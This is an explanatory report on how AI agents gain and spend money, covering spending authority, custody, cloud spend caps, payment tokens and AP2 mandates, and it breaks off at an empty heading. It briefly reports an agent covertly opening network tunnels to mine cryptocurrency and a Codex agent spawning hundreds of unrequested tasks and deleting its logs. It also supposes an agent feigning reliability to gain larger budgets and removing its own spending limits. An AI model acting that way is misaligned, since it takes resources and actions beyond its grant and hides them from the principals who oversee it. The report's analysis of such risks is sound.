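# Money in the hands of AI agents: spending authority, payment systems and assets

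## What it means for an AI agent to have money

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. Some of those tools now let agents spend money. Companies let agents buy computing time and data, shoppers let them find a product and pay for it, and cryptocurrency traders give them wallets and leave them to trade. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that gives it its task and its money, and its operator is whoever runs the software and can switch it off. A company that builds an agent for its own purchasing fills both roles. When someone shops through an agent in ChatGPT, the shopper is the principal and OpenAI is the operator.

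Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes on a meeting of specialists that June, lists four major standards for agent payments that had appeared within the past year. The notes also raise doubts about demand. One of the standards, x402, which lets software pay for a web service as part of requesting it, had reportedly carried more than 150 million transactions, but volumes had since dropped, which raised the question of whether incentives had produced the early numbers. OpenAI had also tried a checkout inside ChatGPT and withdrawn it. The company returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can use it to pay without seeing the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check.

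### Spending, controlling and owning

"The agent has $200" can mean that the agent is allowed to spend someone else's $200, that it controls the password or key that moves the money, or that it legally owns the money. These differences largely determine what happens when something goes wrong.

Spending authority is permission to commit someone else's money within stated limits, such as an employee has with a company card. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, argues that corporate agents need only this authority, with the treasury keeping the cash and the software authorized to create approved obligations. An agent can create an obligation without handling any money, for example by signing a year's contract for a data service that its principal must then pay for.

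Custody is control of the credential or key that can move an asset. An agent can have custody of much more than it has authority to spend. Suppose a principal tells an agent to spend no more than $50 and gives it the password to an account that holds $5,000. The agent has authority to spend $50 but has custody of the full $5,000. Only the agent's compliance, or some check elsewhere in the system, prevents it from spending the other $4,950.

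Legal ownership currently stays with people and organisations. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes an arrangement in which software takes the operational steps while the legal principal remains a human or an institution. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, holds that whoever deploys an agent keeps legal responsibility for what it does. However, participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable pointed out that no legally recognised framework yet exists for delegating payment authority to software.

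The word "wallet" especially obscures these differences. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses "digital wallet" for an address on a blockchain, a balance that a company holds for a customer, and a borrowed payment credential. It also distinguishes agents that directly control the key to a blockchain wallet from those that only have delegated authority to sign.

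### Banks, blockchains and who stands in between

A payment rail is a system that moves money between parties. Munday's examples are card networks, Faster Payments (the UK's quick bank transfer system) and blockchains. For an agent's principal, the most important difference between rails is whether an institution between payer and recipient can intervene.

Ordinary currency, apart from cash, sits in accounts that financial institutions keep, and a payment is an instruction to change the balances. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) calls this a chokepoint, because a bank, or a government acting through it, can monitor a payment, halt it or freeze the account. Institutions can often undo a completed payment too. Card issuers, for example, run a dispute process. Bits about Money's *Finality does not exist in payments*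 describes a routine for reversing even wire transfers, which have a reputation for being final. Staff at the two institutions talk briefly and then put their agreement in writing. The routine relies on good faith between the institutions, so reversal is not guaranteed.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and update by agreement. Assets on it belong to addresses, and each address has a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from it. The network checks that the right key signed a transfer, but not who used the key or whether they had permission. A transfer settles once the computers agree to add it to the ledger, and there is no intermediary bank to complain to. According to *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, a guide from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, people can usually get such a payment back only if the recipient returns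 it.

The two systems also differ in how an agent gains access. Gong notes that an agent cannot simply become a customer in traditional finance, because opening an account requires identity checks, screening and an allocation of liability. A blockchain requires none of these, so any program that can generate a suitable random number can have a key and an address within a second.

The contrast has exceptions. Many people keep cryptocurrency with a company that holds the private keys for them, and that company can refuse to sign a transaction. Exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can refuse customers. A stablecoin is a blockchain token that aims to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar, and a company normally issues it. Marino and Juels note that stablecoin issuers can block an address and freeze or confiscate what it holds, but add that money launderers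 continue to use stablecoins. This matters for agents because the Clifford Chance notes describe stablecoins as the default asset for settling their payments. A freeze stops the recipient from moving the money, but the payer may not get any of it back.

Blockchains can also enforce rules through smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that can hold assets and send them when someone calls the right function. In most cases nobody, including the author, can change the code after launch. A smart contract can act as a wallet that rejects any payment above $50 or to an unknown address, and nothing the agent says can change those limits. But if the code contains a mistake, the principal may be unable to correct it.

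### Six kinds of grant

Principals give agents money in roughly six ways. The order here runs from the firmest hold to the loosest.

With an internal budget, the principal keeps the money and makes the payments. A company's purchasing system records how much the agent may commit, checks each purchase request against that limit, and pays from the company's own accounts if the request is within it. The company can cut the agent off with one edit to the limit. This arrangement works only if the system enforces the limit. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the agent can use an active company card, the company has in practice given the agent the card.

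Cloud credits are a balance with a computing provider that can be spent only on that provider's services. The agent cannot send them to anyone, and the provider can suspend the account. But an agent can turn computing power into money by mining cryptocurrency, which means earning new coins by doing calculations that keep a blockchain running. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

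A payment token is a substitute for a card number. The issuer can limit it to one agent, merchant, amount or period, and can cancel it without cancelling the card. Visa says the tokens in its partnership with OpenAI are tied to specific agents and uses, with authorisation in real time. An agent can pay far more sellers with a token than with cloud credits, but every payment still goes through the bank and the card network.

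With a custodial wallet, a company holds the private keys and signs blockchain transfers at the agent's request. The company can refuse a request, and the principal can tell the company to stop signing. Once a transfer has settled, the company no longer controls the money.

If the agent can read the wallet's key, that last chance to refuse a payment is gone. A principal who keeps a copy of the key can still move the money, but so can the agent and anyone who tricks the agent into revealing the key. The principal cannot reliably take the key back, because copies may survive in a log or a file. The dependable remedy is to move the assets to a new address before someone else moves them.

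The last source of money is gifts and earnings from outsiders, which no principal granted or limited. Anyone can send tokens to a blockchain address without asking. In 2024, outsiders donated tokens on a large scale to the wallet of Truth Terminal, a chatbot. How much control anyone has over such money depends on where it is sent. A customer's payment into a company's bank account is ordinary revenue, whichever agent did the work. If the payment goes to an address whose key only the agent can use, nobody else may be able to withdraw it.

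This order is based on control, not the size of the possible loss. An uncapped payment token on a card with a $10,000 credit line puts far more money at risk than a readable key to a wallet holding $20, even though the principal has better means of recovering money lost through the card.

### Four questions and a train ticket

Four questions bring out the differences between grants:

1. Who can start a payment?
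2. Who can block it before it goes through?
3. Who can end the agent's authority to spend?
4. Who can get spent money back?

A check counts as blocking a payment only if the agent cannot reason its way past it. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, divide a payment into intent, authorisation and settlement. They would confine the AI's variable judgement to the intent and leave the other two stages to fixed rules. By that standard, a card issuer that declines charges over $200 blocks overspending, but an instruction to the agent to stay under $200 does not.

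Revocation ends an agent's power to spend in the future, while clawback recovers money that the agent already holds or has already spent. A principal may be able to do one without the other. If a user cancels a payment token on Tuesday, Monday's purchase still stands. Disputing that purchase is an attempt at clawback, and it leaves the token working. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the law and economics of acting through AI agents, says revocation should invalidate the agent's active credentials and stop actions already in the queue, while the user keeps the underlying account. Without effective revocation, the paper argues, delegation starts to resemble handing the account over.

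Suppose a user gives an assistant $200 to book a train. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that a ChatGPT Wallet user adds a card once, then reviews each purchase and its total and approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The assistant can find the ticket and prepare the payment, but only the user can start it. The card issuer can block the payment, and the railway can block it by refusing to deal with agents. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Meta's shopping agent and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents' access to its platforms. The user can end the arrangement by withdrawing the card. If the ticket is wrong, the user can try to get a refund under the railway's terms and, for eligible disputes, use the card's existing protections.

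If the user instead puts the same $200 into a stablecoin wallet whose key the assistant can read, and the railway accepts stablecoins, the assistant can start the payment alone. So can anyone else who obtains the key. No bank can block the payment. The stablecoin's issuer could freeze an address, but is unlikely to do so over a train ticket. To be confident that the assistant can no longer spend the money, the user has to move the remaining balance elsewhere. Once a payment is made, the user gets the money back only if the railway returns it. But the assistant cannot spend more than the $200 in the wallet.

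Whether an agent can overspend depends on how its limit is enforced. The roundtable considered an agent with a limit of £200 that finds the product for £202. In the train example, a $202 fare would fail in the stablecoin wallet for lack of funds, and on a payment token because of its hard cap of $200. If the limit is only an instruction and the card can cover the fare, the assistant may buy the ticket, leaving the user to argue about whether the purchase was authorised.

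The wording of the task also affects how much discretion the assistant has. The Clifford Chance notes contrast "if I board a train, pay for it" with "find me the best price". The second, broader instruction lets the assistant choose among sellers and conditions, which gives it many more ways to spend the $200 badly without breaking any rule. Participants expected early lawsuits over agents that run up large costs while legitimately pursuing what the user asked for.

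### Why the subject matters for AI risk

Few principals would worry about a $200 train budget, but grants tend to grow when an agent uses them well. OpenAI expects users to move from approving each purchase to letting an agent buy on its own within limits on amount, category or time. Mao and colleagues describe a range from agents that only give advice to agents that manage a whole portfolio under high-level goals. A principal has good reason to give an agent more authority as it proves reliable, which gives an agent with aims its principal would reject a reason to look reliable while the sums are small.

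Money also buys other things that an agent could use. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's coding agents, which could eventually buy more inference (the computing that runs an AI model) and other services within limits that users set. Marino and Juels argue that evaluators should count mere access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, because resources help with almost any goal. That seems too strong for a wallet holding $20, since the danger depends heavily on how large the balance grows and who can still stop a payment.

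## Budgets, cloud credits and prepaid accounts

Many agents run up costs without holding a balance. A company that wants an agent to test software or query an AI model usually opens an account in its own name with a cloud or AI provider and lets the agent use it. The provider then bills the company for what the agent uses.

To let an agent buy computing services, a company opens an account with a provider and attaches a card, an invoicing agreement or a prepaid balance. It then creates a credential for the agent, usually an API key, which is a secret string that the agent's software sends with each request to identify the account to charge. The provider meters the agent's use, counting tokens (short pieces of text) for an AI model and seconds or hours for a rented server, and deducts the cost from the balance or adds it to a bill. The key gives the agent spending authority, but the agent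 cannot use it to move money out of the company's bank account.

Each charge is usually small, but agents make many of them. Tom's Hardware reported that Peter Steinberger, the developer of the agent software OpenClaw, ran up $1,305,088.81 of OpenAI usage in 30 days with a team of three people and about 100 coding agents. The total covered 7.6 million requests, at an average of about 17 cents each. Steinberger works for OpenAI, which paid the bill, and the agents were doing what the team wanted. A provider could not have distinguished this from a malfunction by the total alone, so the principal has to decide what amount is excessive.

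### Alerts and hard caps

An alert sends a message when spending passes a threshold but lets the service continue, while a hard cap stops the service. The two are easy to confuse because a customer sets either one by entering a dollar amount. According to *Spend limits*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, requests continue after an alert but fail with an error once spending reaches a hard limit, which the customer must switch on separately. Anthropic also offers caps that stop service. According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), an organisation can set a monthly cap for all its usage and further limits for individual workspaces. A request over the limit returns an error message with the time when access resumes.

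The largest cloud providers added comparable caps only in 2026. Google previewed its version in July and has since made it generally available, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services qualify: two that provide AI models and tools for building agents, and two that run customers' code. When spending reaches the cap, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google pauses new use of the service until the next month, but lets requests in progress finish and keeps charging for persistent resources such as storage. The customer pays for any spending above the cap. If someone lifts the cap mid-month, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

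Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced spend limits on 16 September 2026, so far for a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops everything in it, and deletes the project's data if the owner does nothing for 90 days. Other customers rely on an older tool, AWS Budgets, which uses billing data. AWS updates this data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that customers may overspend before they are notified. Customers can set up an automatic action, such as blocking new servers from starting, but it depends on the same delayed data. According to Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness*, Microsoft's cloud is no faster, usually exporting billing data daily.

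*We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) argues that providers should apply hard caps unless a customer opts out, because coding agents make it easy to start something that costs money. The usual objection is that businesses don't want a budget setting to shut down their services. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) treats this as a choice between two failures, a stopped service and a growing bill. Heaton would cap experiments and internal tools, but not an online shop on its busiest day. Most agent projects are closer to experiments, so a hard cap suits them.

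A spending cap also depends on accurate metering. In July 2026, a fault at AWS caused some customers to see estimated bills in the billions of dollars (Shanklin, 2026, *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*). A cap that acted on those estimates would have shut down customers' services without cause.

### The cost of a late warning

After an agent passes a threshold, it can keep spending until the provider's data catches up and a person or program acts on it. This gives a simple formula:

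overshoot = spending rate × (reporting delay + reaction time)

Suppose an agent runs 50 jobs in parallel at $40 an hour each, or $2,000 an hour. If the billing data takes eight hours to show that spending has passed the threshold, and someone takes another hour to stop the jobs, the agent spends $2,000 × (8 + 1) = $18,000 beyond the threshold. Lowering the threshold from $1,000 to $500 hardly helps, because it brings the warning forward by only 15 minutes.

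The formula assumes a steady rate of spending, but an agent's spending can accelerate. If this one added another 50 jobs at the start of each new hour, the same nine hours would cost $90,000. People can also take much longer than an hour to react. In Heaton's example, an email arrives at midnight on a Saturday and goes unread until Monday. The reaction time is then at least 24 hours, which costs at least $48,000 at $2,000 an hour.

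An automatic shutdown removes the reaction time but only reduces the overshoot from $18,000 to $16,000. A principal gains more by shortening the delay or lowering the rate of spending. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) points out that AWS's activity log records a server launch within minutes, while the cost can take a day to appear in billing data. A company that watches the log can therefore act long before the bill changes. It can also block the agent's account from starting expensive servers. If each of the 50 jobs could cost at most $1 an hour, the nine-hour overshoot would be $450.

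Spending can exceed hard caps too, though normally by less. Google told customers that its caps on AI services act within minutes, and OpenAI acknowledges that recorded spending can slightly exceed its limit. But Morales reported in Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap received an $18,000 bill after an attacker sent 60,000 requests using a forgotten public key.

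Agents can exceed a budget when software enforces the limit only after they have spent the money. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) set a one-cent ceiling, but two runs reached estimated costs of about 48 and 40 cents before stopping, because the software hadn't reserved the money beforehand. These sums are trivial, but the overshoot can be much larger when jobs run in parallel. If 50 jobs check the budget at the same time, when $10 is left, and each starts a $10 request, they spend $500 in total. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the maximum cost of each request before starting it.

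### Paying before or after

A principal can pay in advance for credit that the agent draws down, or be billed afterwards for whatever the agent used. Prepayment limits the loss, so a company that deposits $500 and turns off automatic top-up can lose only about $500, however badly the agent behaves. Automatic top-up removes that limit because the provider charges the card again whenever the balance runs low. Free credits from a provider have the same weakness if the account also has a card on file, since the provider can charge the card for use beyond the credits.

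A prepaid balance limits spending only approximately, because the provider may take time to notice that it is empty. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to set organization usage limits?*, one user advised others to deposit less than they could afford to lose, because an account could go negative for hours before OpenAI cut it off.

A fixed-price subscription limits the loss in a similar way. In a forum post titled *GPT-5.6*, a user reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used up their entire allowance on 29 July 2026 and produced nothing. The user suspected that the program had got stuck in a loop of restarts after about 25,000 calls. On an account billed after use, such a loop would have kept adding to the bill.

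### Runaway bills

The most detailed public case comes from May 2026. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run for practice, by a deadline. According to InfoQ, the agent chose a setup of five large servers with supporting equipment, then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, which duplicated all of it. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work. Kelly cautions on the blog of the software company Waxell that the story relies on a write-up by Lan Tian, a network engineer, and on the operator's own statements.

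*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a faster case, taken from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company came across a corrupted record, its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid API calls, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. An alert based on daily billing data would have come too late, but a limit on retries would have stopped the loop almost at once.

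Agents can also multiply their own work by creating child tasks. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that on 10 July 2026 a Codex agent turned one request to check a user interface into 826 child tasks, including unrequested work on servers and login systems. The agent had no spending cap and deleted most of its logs. The $78,000 is an estimate of the token cost rather than an invoice, so it is weaker evidence than the DN42 card charge.

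Slow spending can do more damage than any of these. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed deployment of Anthropic's Claude for coding tasks, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That averages roughly $12,000 a day, far less than the $43,500 a day that Steinberger's agents used on purpose. A modest cap on that one project would have caught the spending, but an alert on Amazon's total spending probably would not have.

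### Ending the grant

A metered account is among the easiest grants to end, because the principal can delete the agent's key and the provider will reject the next request. If the principal does not know which key is responsible, it can shut down a larger part of the account. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* describes how to switch off billing for a project automatically, which terminates every Google Cloud service in it. The provider can also close the account, and the agent usually cannot transfer credits elsewhere first.

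This works only if the agent cannot give itself more access. An agent with administrator rights may be able to create new keys or whole new accounts, which keep working after the principal deletes the original key. It may also be able to remove its own limits. AWS lets a project's owner remove a spend limit at any time. According to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*, anyone with an administrator key can delete the organisation's hard limit with one command. On Google Cloud, moving a project to a different billing account deletes its caps and restarts any service that a cap had paused. A principal should therefore withhold all of these permissions from the agent.

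Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* recommends a separate account for each agent experiment, with rules imposed by a central account. A budget action run from the central account can block new servers in the agent's account, but it cannot stop the ones already running.

An agent can commit its principal to cloud charges that continue after the agent loses access. Cloud providers offer discounts to customers who agree to pay for a fixed amount of capacity for a year or more. If an agent signs up for a server at an illustrative $2 an hour for one year, the principal owes $17,520 even if the agent's access is revoked the next day. A hard spending cap may not stop these charges. Heaton notes that Google continues to bill for fixed commitments after a cap takes effect. The buyer can also keep or sell some cloud purchases, such as domain names. AWS allows projects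 with a spend limit to buy only one domain every 24 hours.

An agent, or a thief with its key, can also use the service to make money. InfoQ describes selling access to AI models as a quicker way to do this than mining cryptocurrency. A miner has to set up servers and wait for coins, but a reseller can start immediately. Attackers who stole AWS keys from a three-person agency ran up $14,000 in a day by using Claude through the agency's account, which normally cost $10 to $15 a month. Deleting the keys would not recover anything the attackers had earned. No AI agent was at fault, but one with the same keys could have done the same thing.

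Each provider's cap covers only that provider. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, makes this point about five spending controls that OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google introduced between June and August 2026. An agent with keys to three providers, each with a $1,000 cap, can spend $3,000. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, reports a similar rule at Uber. After exhausting its 2026 AI budget in four months, the company limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, so someone with three tools can spend $4,500 a month.

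One solution is to send every request through a gateway with its own meter. *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets* (Philemon, McKenney and Zheng, 2026) describes a gateway from the hosting company Vercel that refuses further requests once a key, project or team reaches its dollar limit. This works only if the agent has no other keys that bypass the gateway.

Customers also depend on providers to keep these controls in place. Baker notes that OpenAI removed its hard API caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. In a forum thread called *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one customer reported that the settings had disappeared and that a project with a $1,000 cap had reached $1,800.

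### Cloud services that let agents pay other companies

Cloud providers have begun to sell tools that let agents pay outside sellers. AWS introduced the most developed of these, AgentCore Payments, as a preview in April 2026 and has since made it generally available. According to AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026), a developer first connects a wallet from one of two payment companies, Coinbase or Stripe, and sets a spending limit for the session. When the agent requests a paid web page or data service, the seller's server replies with a request for payment, and AgentCore pays from the wallet using the x402 standard.

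The user funds the wallet with a card or USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and authorises the agent to spend from it. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that AWS stores the developer's credentials separately and uses short-lived tokens to instruct the wallet provider, so the agent never handles the credentials directly. The agent can agree to a maximum price instead of a fixed one, which suits services such as computing, where the cost depends on use.

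Mumega's *Agentic Payments (x402, AP2)* (2026) describes Google's AP2 as an open protocol with more than 60 participating organisations, and says that Microsoft, by contrast, handles agents' purchases through its software marketplace's billing system.

A payment session in AgentCore has an expiry time and, optionally, a budget. AWS's *Create a payment session* specifies that the service denies further payments once the session expires or the agent reaches the budget. But each budget applies to only one session. An agent that runs 1,000 sessions with a $5 budget each can spend $5,000 if the wallet holds that much, so the principal also needs to limit the wallet's balance and control who can open sessions. AWS offers an add-on that lets an AI coding agent set up the wallet connection and the session. A developer who uses it should check the budget the coding agent chose, and should not let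 the agent that spends the money open new sessions.

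## Cards and bank accounts that agents can charge

A cloud account pays one provider, but a card works at almost any online shop. An agent with a card can buy nearly anything its user can, from sellers who don't know what the user told it to do. Banks and card networks already have ways to refuse a payment, and most new payment schemes for agents build on those methods.

### From instruction to settlement

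In OpenAI's launch video for ChatGPT Wallet, a user asks a "dot", a personal agent with its own cloud computer and browser, for a gift on a budget of about $100. The dot suggests a herb gift set for $59.97 before tax. The user agrees and approves a total of $66.30, and the dot reports back once the order is complete. Park's (2026) Korean guide to OpenAI's help pages and terms, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, describes the steps the user doesn't see.

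The user enrols a card by typing its details into a secure form outside the chat. The details go to a payment processor, and OpenAI receives only a substitute for the card number and a few details such as the last four digits. OpenAI accepts US-issued credit cards from American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. It does not accept debit cards, so a bad purchase goes on a credit card bill that the user has yet to pay instead of coming straight out of a bank account. The bank can refuse at this stage too. It may ask for a code, and Chase requires its customers to approve the link in its app.

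Next, the dot visits the shop's ordinary website, fills a basket and stops just before payment. The shop can refuse by blocking the dot's browser. Otherwise, the user sees a screen with the shop, the items, the total, the card, the delivery details and any recurring charge. To approve the purchase, the user presses a button and passes the security check. Under OpenAI's terms, this approval covers only what the screen showed, and the dot has to ask again if anything important changes before payment.

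With ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues a payment token only after the user approves, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026). The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, which the agent enters on the shop's payment page. Even then, the shop's fraud software can reject the order, or the bank that issued the card can decline the charge.

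If the card issuer authorises the charge, it reserves the money. The shop usually collects the money when it ships the goods, and the banks settle with each other over the next few days. The shop can still cancel before shipping. After that, the shop handles returns and the card issuer handles disputes.

Since the token comes last, a dot that a malicious web page has hijacked has no card number to give away until the user approves something. Even after approval, the dot never sees the real card number, but it can read the token and type it into a form, so a convincing fake checkout page might get it to enter the token there. How much a thief could then take depends on the limits the network attached to the token. A token would be nearly worthless to a thief if it worked for only one shop and $66.30, but could be worth much more without those limits.

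The Wallet's checks also apply only to purchases made through the Wallet. Fortune reported in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (December 2026) that dots can buy things through any account a user connects. If a connected shop account has a saved card, the dot may be able to use that card without the Wallet's approval screen. A user who wants to approve every purchase can avoid this by removing saved cards from any shop account the dot can use.

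The Wallet is so far open only to adults in the US who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro. Steele reports that OpenAI expects agents to later buy on their own within set limits. Users would approve these purchases in advance, and extra safeguards would build on the present biometric checks and records. For that to work, shops and banks need a way to tell whether an order fits a rule the user set hours or days earlier.

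### Mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy and on what terms. Google launched it in 2025 with three kinds of mandate. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, an intent mandate recorded the user's request, a cart mandate recorded approval of the final basket, and a payment mandate covered the payment. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, and the mandates now have different names.

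AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the card token or other means of payment), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either kind can be open, containing the user's conditions, such as a maximum price, or closed, authorising one finished order. The open mandates roughly replace the old intent mandate, and the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the old cart mandate.

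When the user is present, the process resembles a ChatGPT Wallet purchase:

1. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The user sees the order on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model can alter.
3. The user approves and signs both closed mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a means of payment.
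5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the order it signed, then charges the user.

The merchant's signature prevents an agent from showing the user one price and agreeing to another. Each mandate contains a hash of the signed order, a short string computed from the order's text. If anyone changes the price, even by a cent, the hash no longer matches and the merchant has to reject the order.

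When the user will be away at the time of purchase, they give approval in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how this works. The agent first states its understanding of what it should buy. The user confirms this with a biometric or similar check and signs the open mandates. The agent can then shop alone. When it finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The open mandates identify the agent's key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without also stealing the key.

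An agent with a valid mandate may still have to involve its user in a purchase. A merchant that is unsure whether its product fits the request can require the user to confirm, and the bank, the merchant or the credential provider can ask for an extra check, such as approval in a banking app. If the agent tries to buy concert tickets at 3 a.m. while its user is asleep, the purchase may fail.

The AP2 specification warns that "the Agent itself is a potential attacker", so it requires every check on a mandate to run in fixed code, even if the merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers. AP2 does not move money itself. As the payments company Eco explains, payments settle on the rail used by the chosen payment method.

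### A mandate for $150

Suppose a user who wants a coffee grinder signs two open mandates at 9 a.m. on Monday. The Checkout Mandate allows one coffee grinder, and the Payment Mandate allows up to $150 on one particular card. Each mandate records an expiry time 86,400 seconds (24 hours) after its creation. At 4 p.m. the agent finds two grinders. The local sales tax is 8% and applies to the grinder but not to delivery.

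| | First grinder | Second grinder |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $129.00 | $139.00 |
| Delivery | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Tax | $10.32 | $11.12 |
| Total | $145.32 | $156.12 |
| Result | Passes | Fails by $6.12 |

The merchant confirms that the first order is for a coffee grinder, and the credential provider confirms that the total, the card and the time meet the user's conditions. The credential provider returns a signed rejection for the second order, although its list price is below $150, and the agent can try another order. An agent that compared only list prices would have made a mistake, but the user would not have been charged for it.

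This division of checks has a weakness, because only the merchant checks the product, and the merchant wants the sale. If the agent orders a $120 espresso machine instead, the credential provider sees an acceptable amount on the right card. The payment can then go through if the merchant skips its check. The user would at least have good evidence in a dispute, because anyone comparing the mandate with the order could see that they did not match.

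Code also has to be able to test each condition. It can check for "one coffee grinder" if the shop's catalogue gives coffee grinders their own product code, but it can't check for "a good coffee grinder". The protocol lets companies invent new conditions, but each must come with an exact method for deciding whether an order meets it.

The agent might also try to use the same mandate twice. If it sent the $145.32 order to two shops at once, each shop would see a valid order, and the user could pay $290.64 for two grinders. The specification forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection, but a faulty or hijacked agent might ignore that rule. The credential provider is best placed to notice the duplicate, since it receives both payment requests. The AP2 page on payment mandates also lists a total spending budget and conditions for repeated use, which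 suit tasks such as a weekly grocery order.

Splitting the mandates helps protect the user's privacy. The merchant needs to know that the user wants a grinder, but not that the user would pay $150 for one. A merchant that knew the cap could raise the price of a $129 grinder to just under $150. The specification requires agents to reveal only the conditions needed for a particular check, so they can show the cap only to the companies that handle the payment.

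If the user buys a grinder in person at noon, the open mandates remain valid for another 21 hours. The main specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, but gives no procedure for withdrawing a signed mandate early. The user would have to stop the agent, or get the credential provider or the bank to refuse the payment.

### What other schemes limit

Visa's partnership with OpenAI, announced in June 2026, relies on tokens tied to specific agents. The user can also set spending caps, restrict merchants and choose which purchases need approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Other software cannot use an agent's token, but the agent can use it at different merchants and may choose badly, so the user needs the caps as well.

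Visa is also changing its tokens and the data it captures with each purchase to prevent a new kind of failure. Jack Forestell, an executive at Visa, told Fortune (2026) that disputes might change in cases where the customer's intent and the merchant's processing were both right but "something happened in the middle". An agent misreading a request would be one example.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe in 2025, uses narrower tokens. VentureBeat reports that each token works only for specific merchants and amounts and requires the user's permission. A thief could not spend a stolen token at another shop. The tokens are less convenient, though, because an agent that compares ten shops needs a new one for whichever shop it chooses.

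This protocol also requires more work from shops. OpenAI used it for Instant Checkout, its first attempt at purchases inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT sent each order's details to the merchant's own systems, so the merchant had to add support for the protocol or connect through Stripe. The Next Web reports that retailers balked at the 4% fee, few people used the feature, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026. For now, ChatGPT Wallet uses the shop's existing payment page instead, and OpenAI takes no cut of purchases.

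Mastercard's developer guide describes several levels of support for agents. At the first two, agents navigate web pages designed for people and fill in forms. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* instead recommends a direct connection between the agent and the shop, partly because shops' defences against malicious bots also hinder useful agents. Mastercard has its own tokens for agents. Beyond shopping, its products include Agent Pay for Machines, and Fortune reported in June that the company had announced a way for agents to procure services.

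A user can cancel a Visa or Mastercard token through the bank that issued the card. Stripe's tokens can expire automatically, and the company that issued a token for the agent can revoke it early. The simplest way to stop the next ChatGPT Wallet purchase is to refuse to approve it.

Support for bank accounts is less developed than support for cards. AP2's first version supports "pull" payments, such as card payments, in which the merchant uses the customer's details to request money. Its developers plan to add "push" payments, in which the customer's side sends the money, such as transfers through India's UPI or Brazil's PIX. The rules for mandates already partly provide for this by letting a user restrict which payment initiation service, a company that starts bank transfers for customers, the agent may use. That restriction matters more for a transfer than for a card payment, since a transfer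 takes money directly from the user's account and is usually harder to dispute.

### Adoption and blocking

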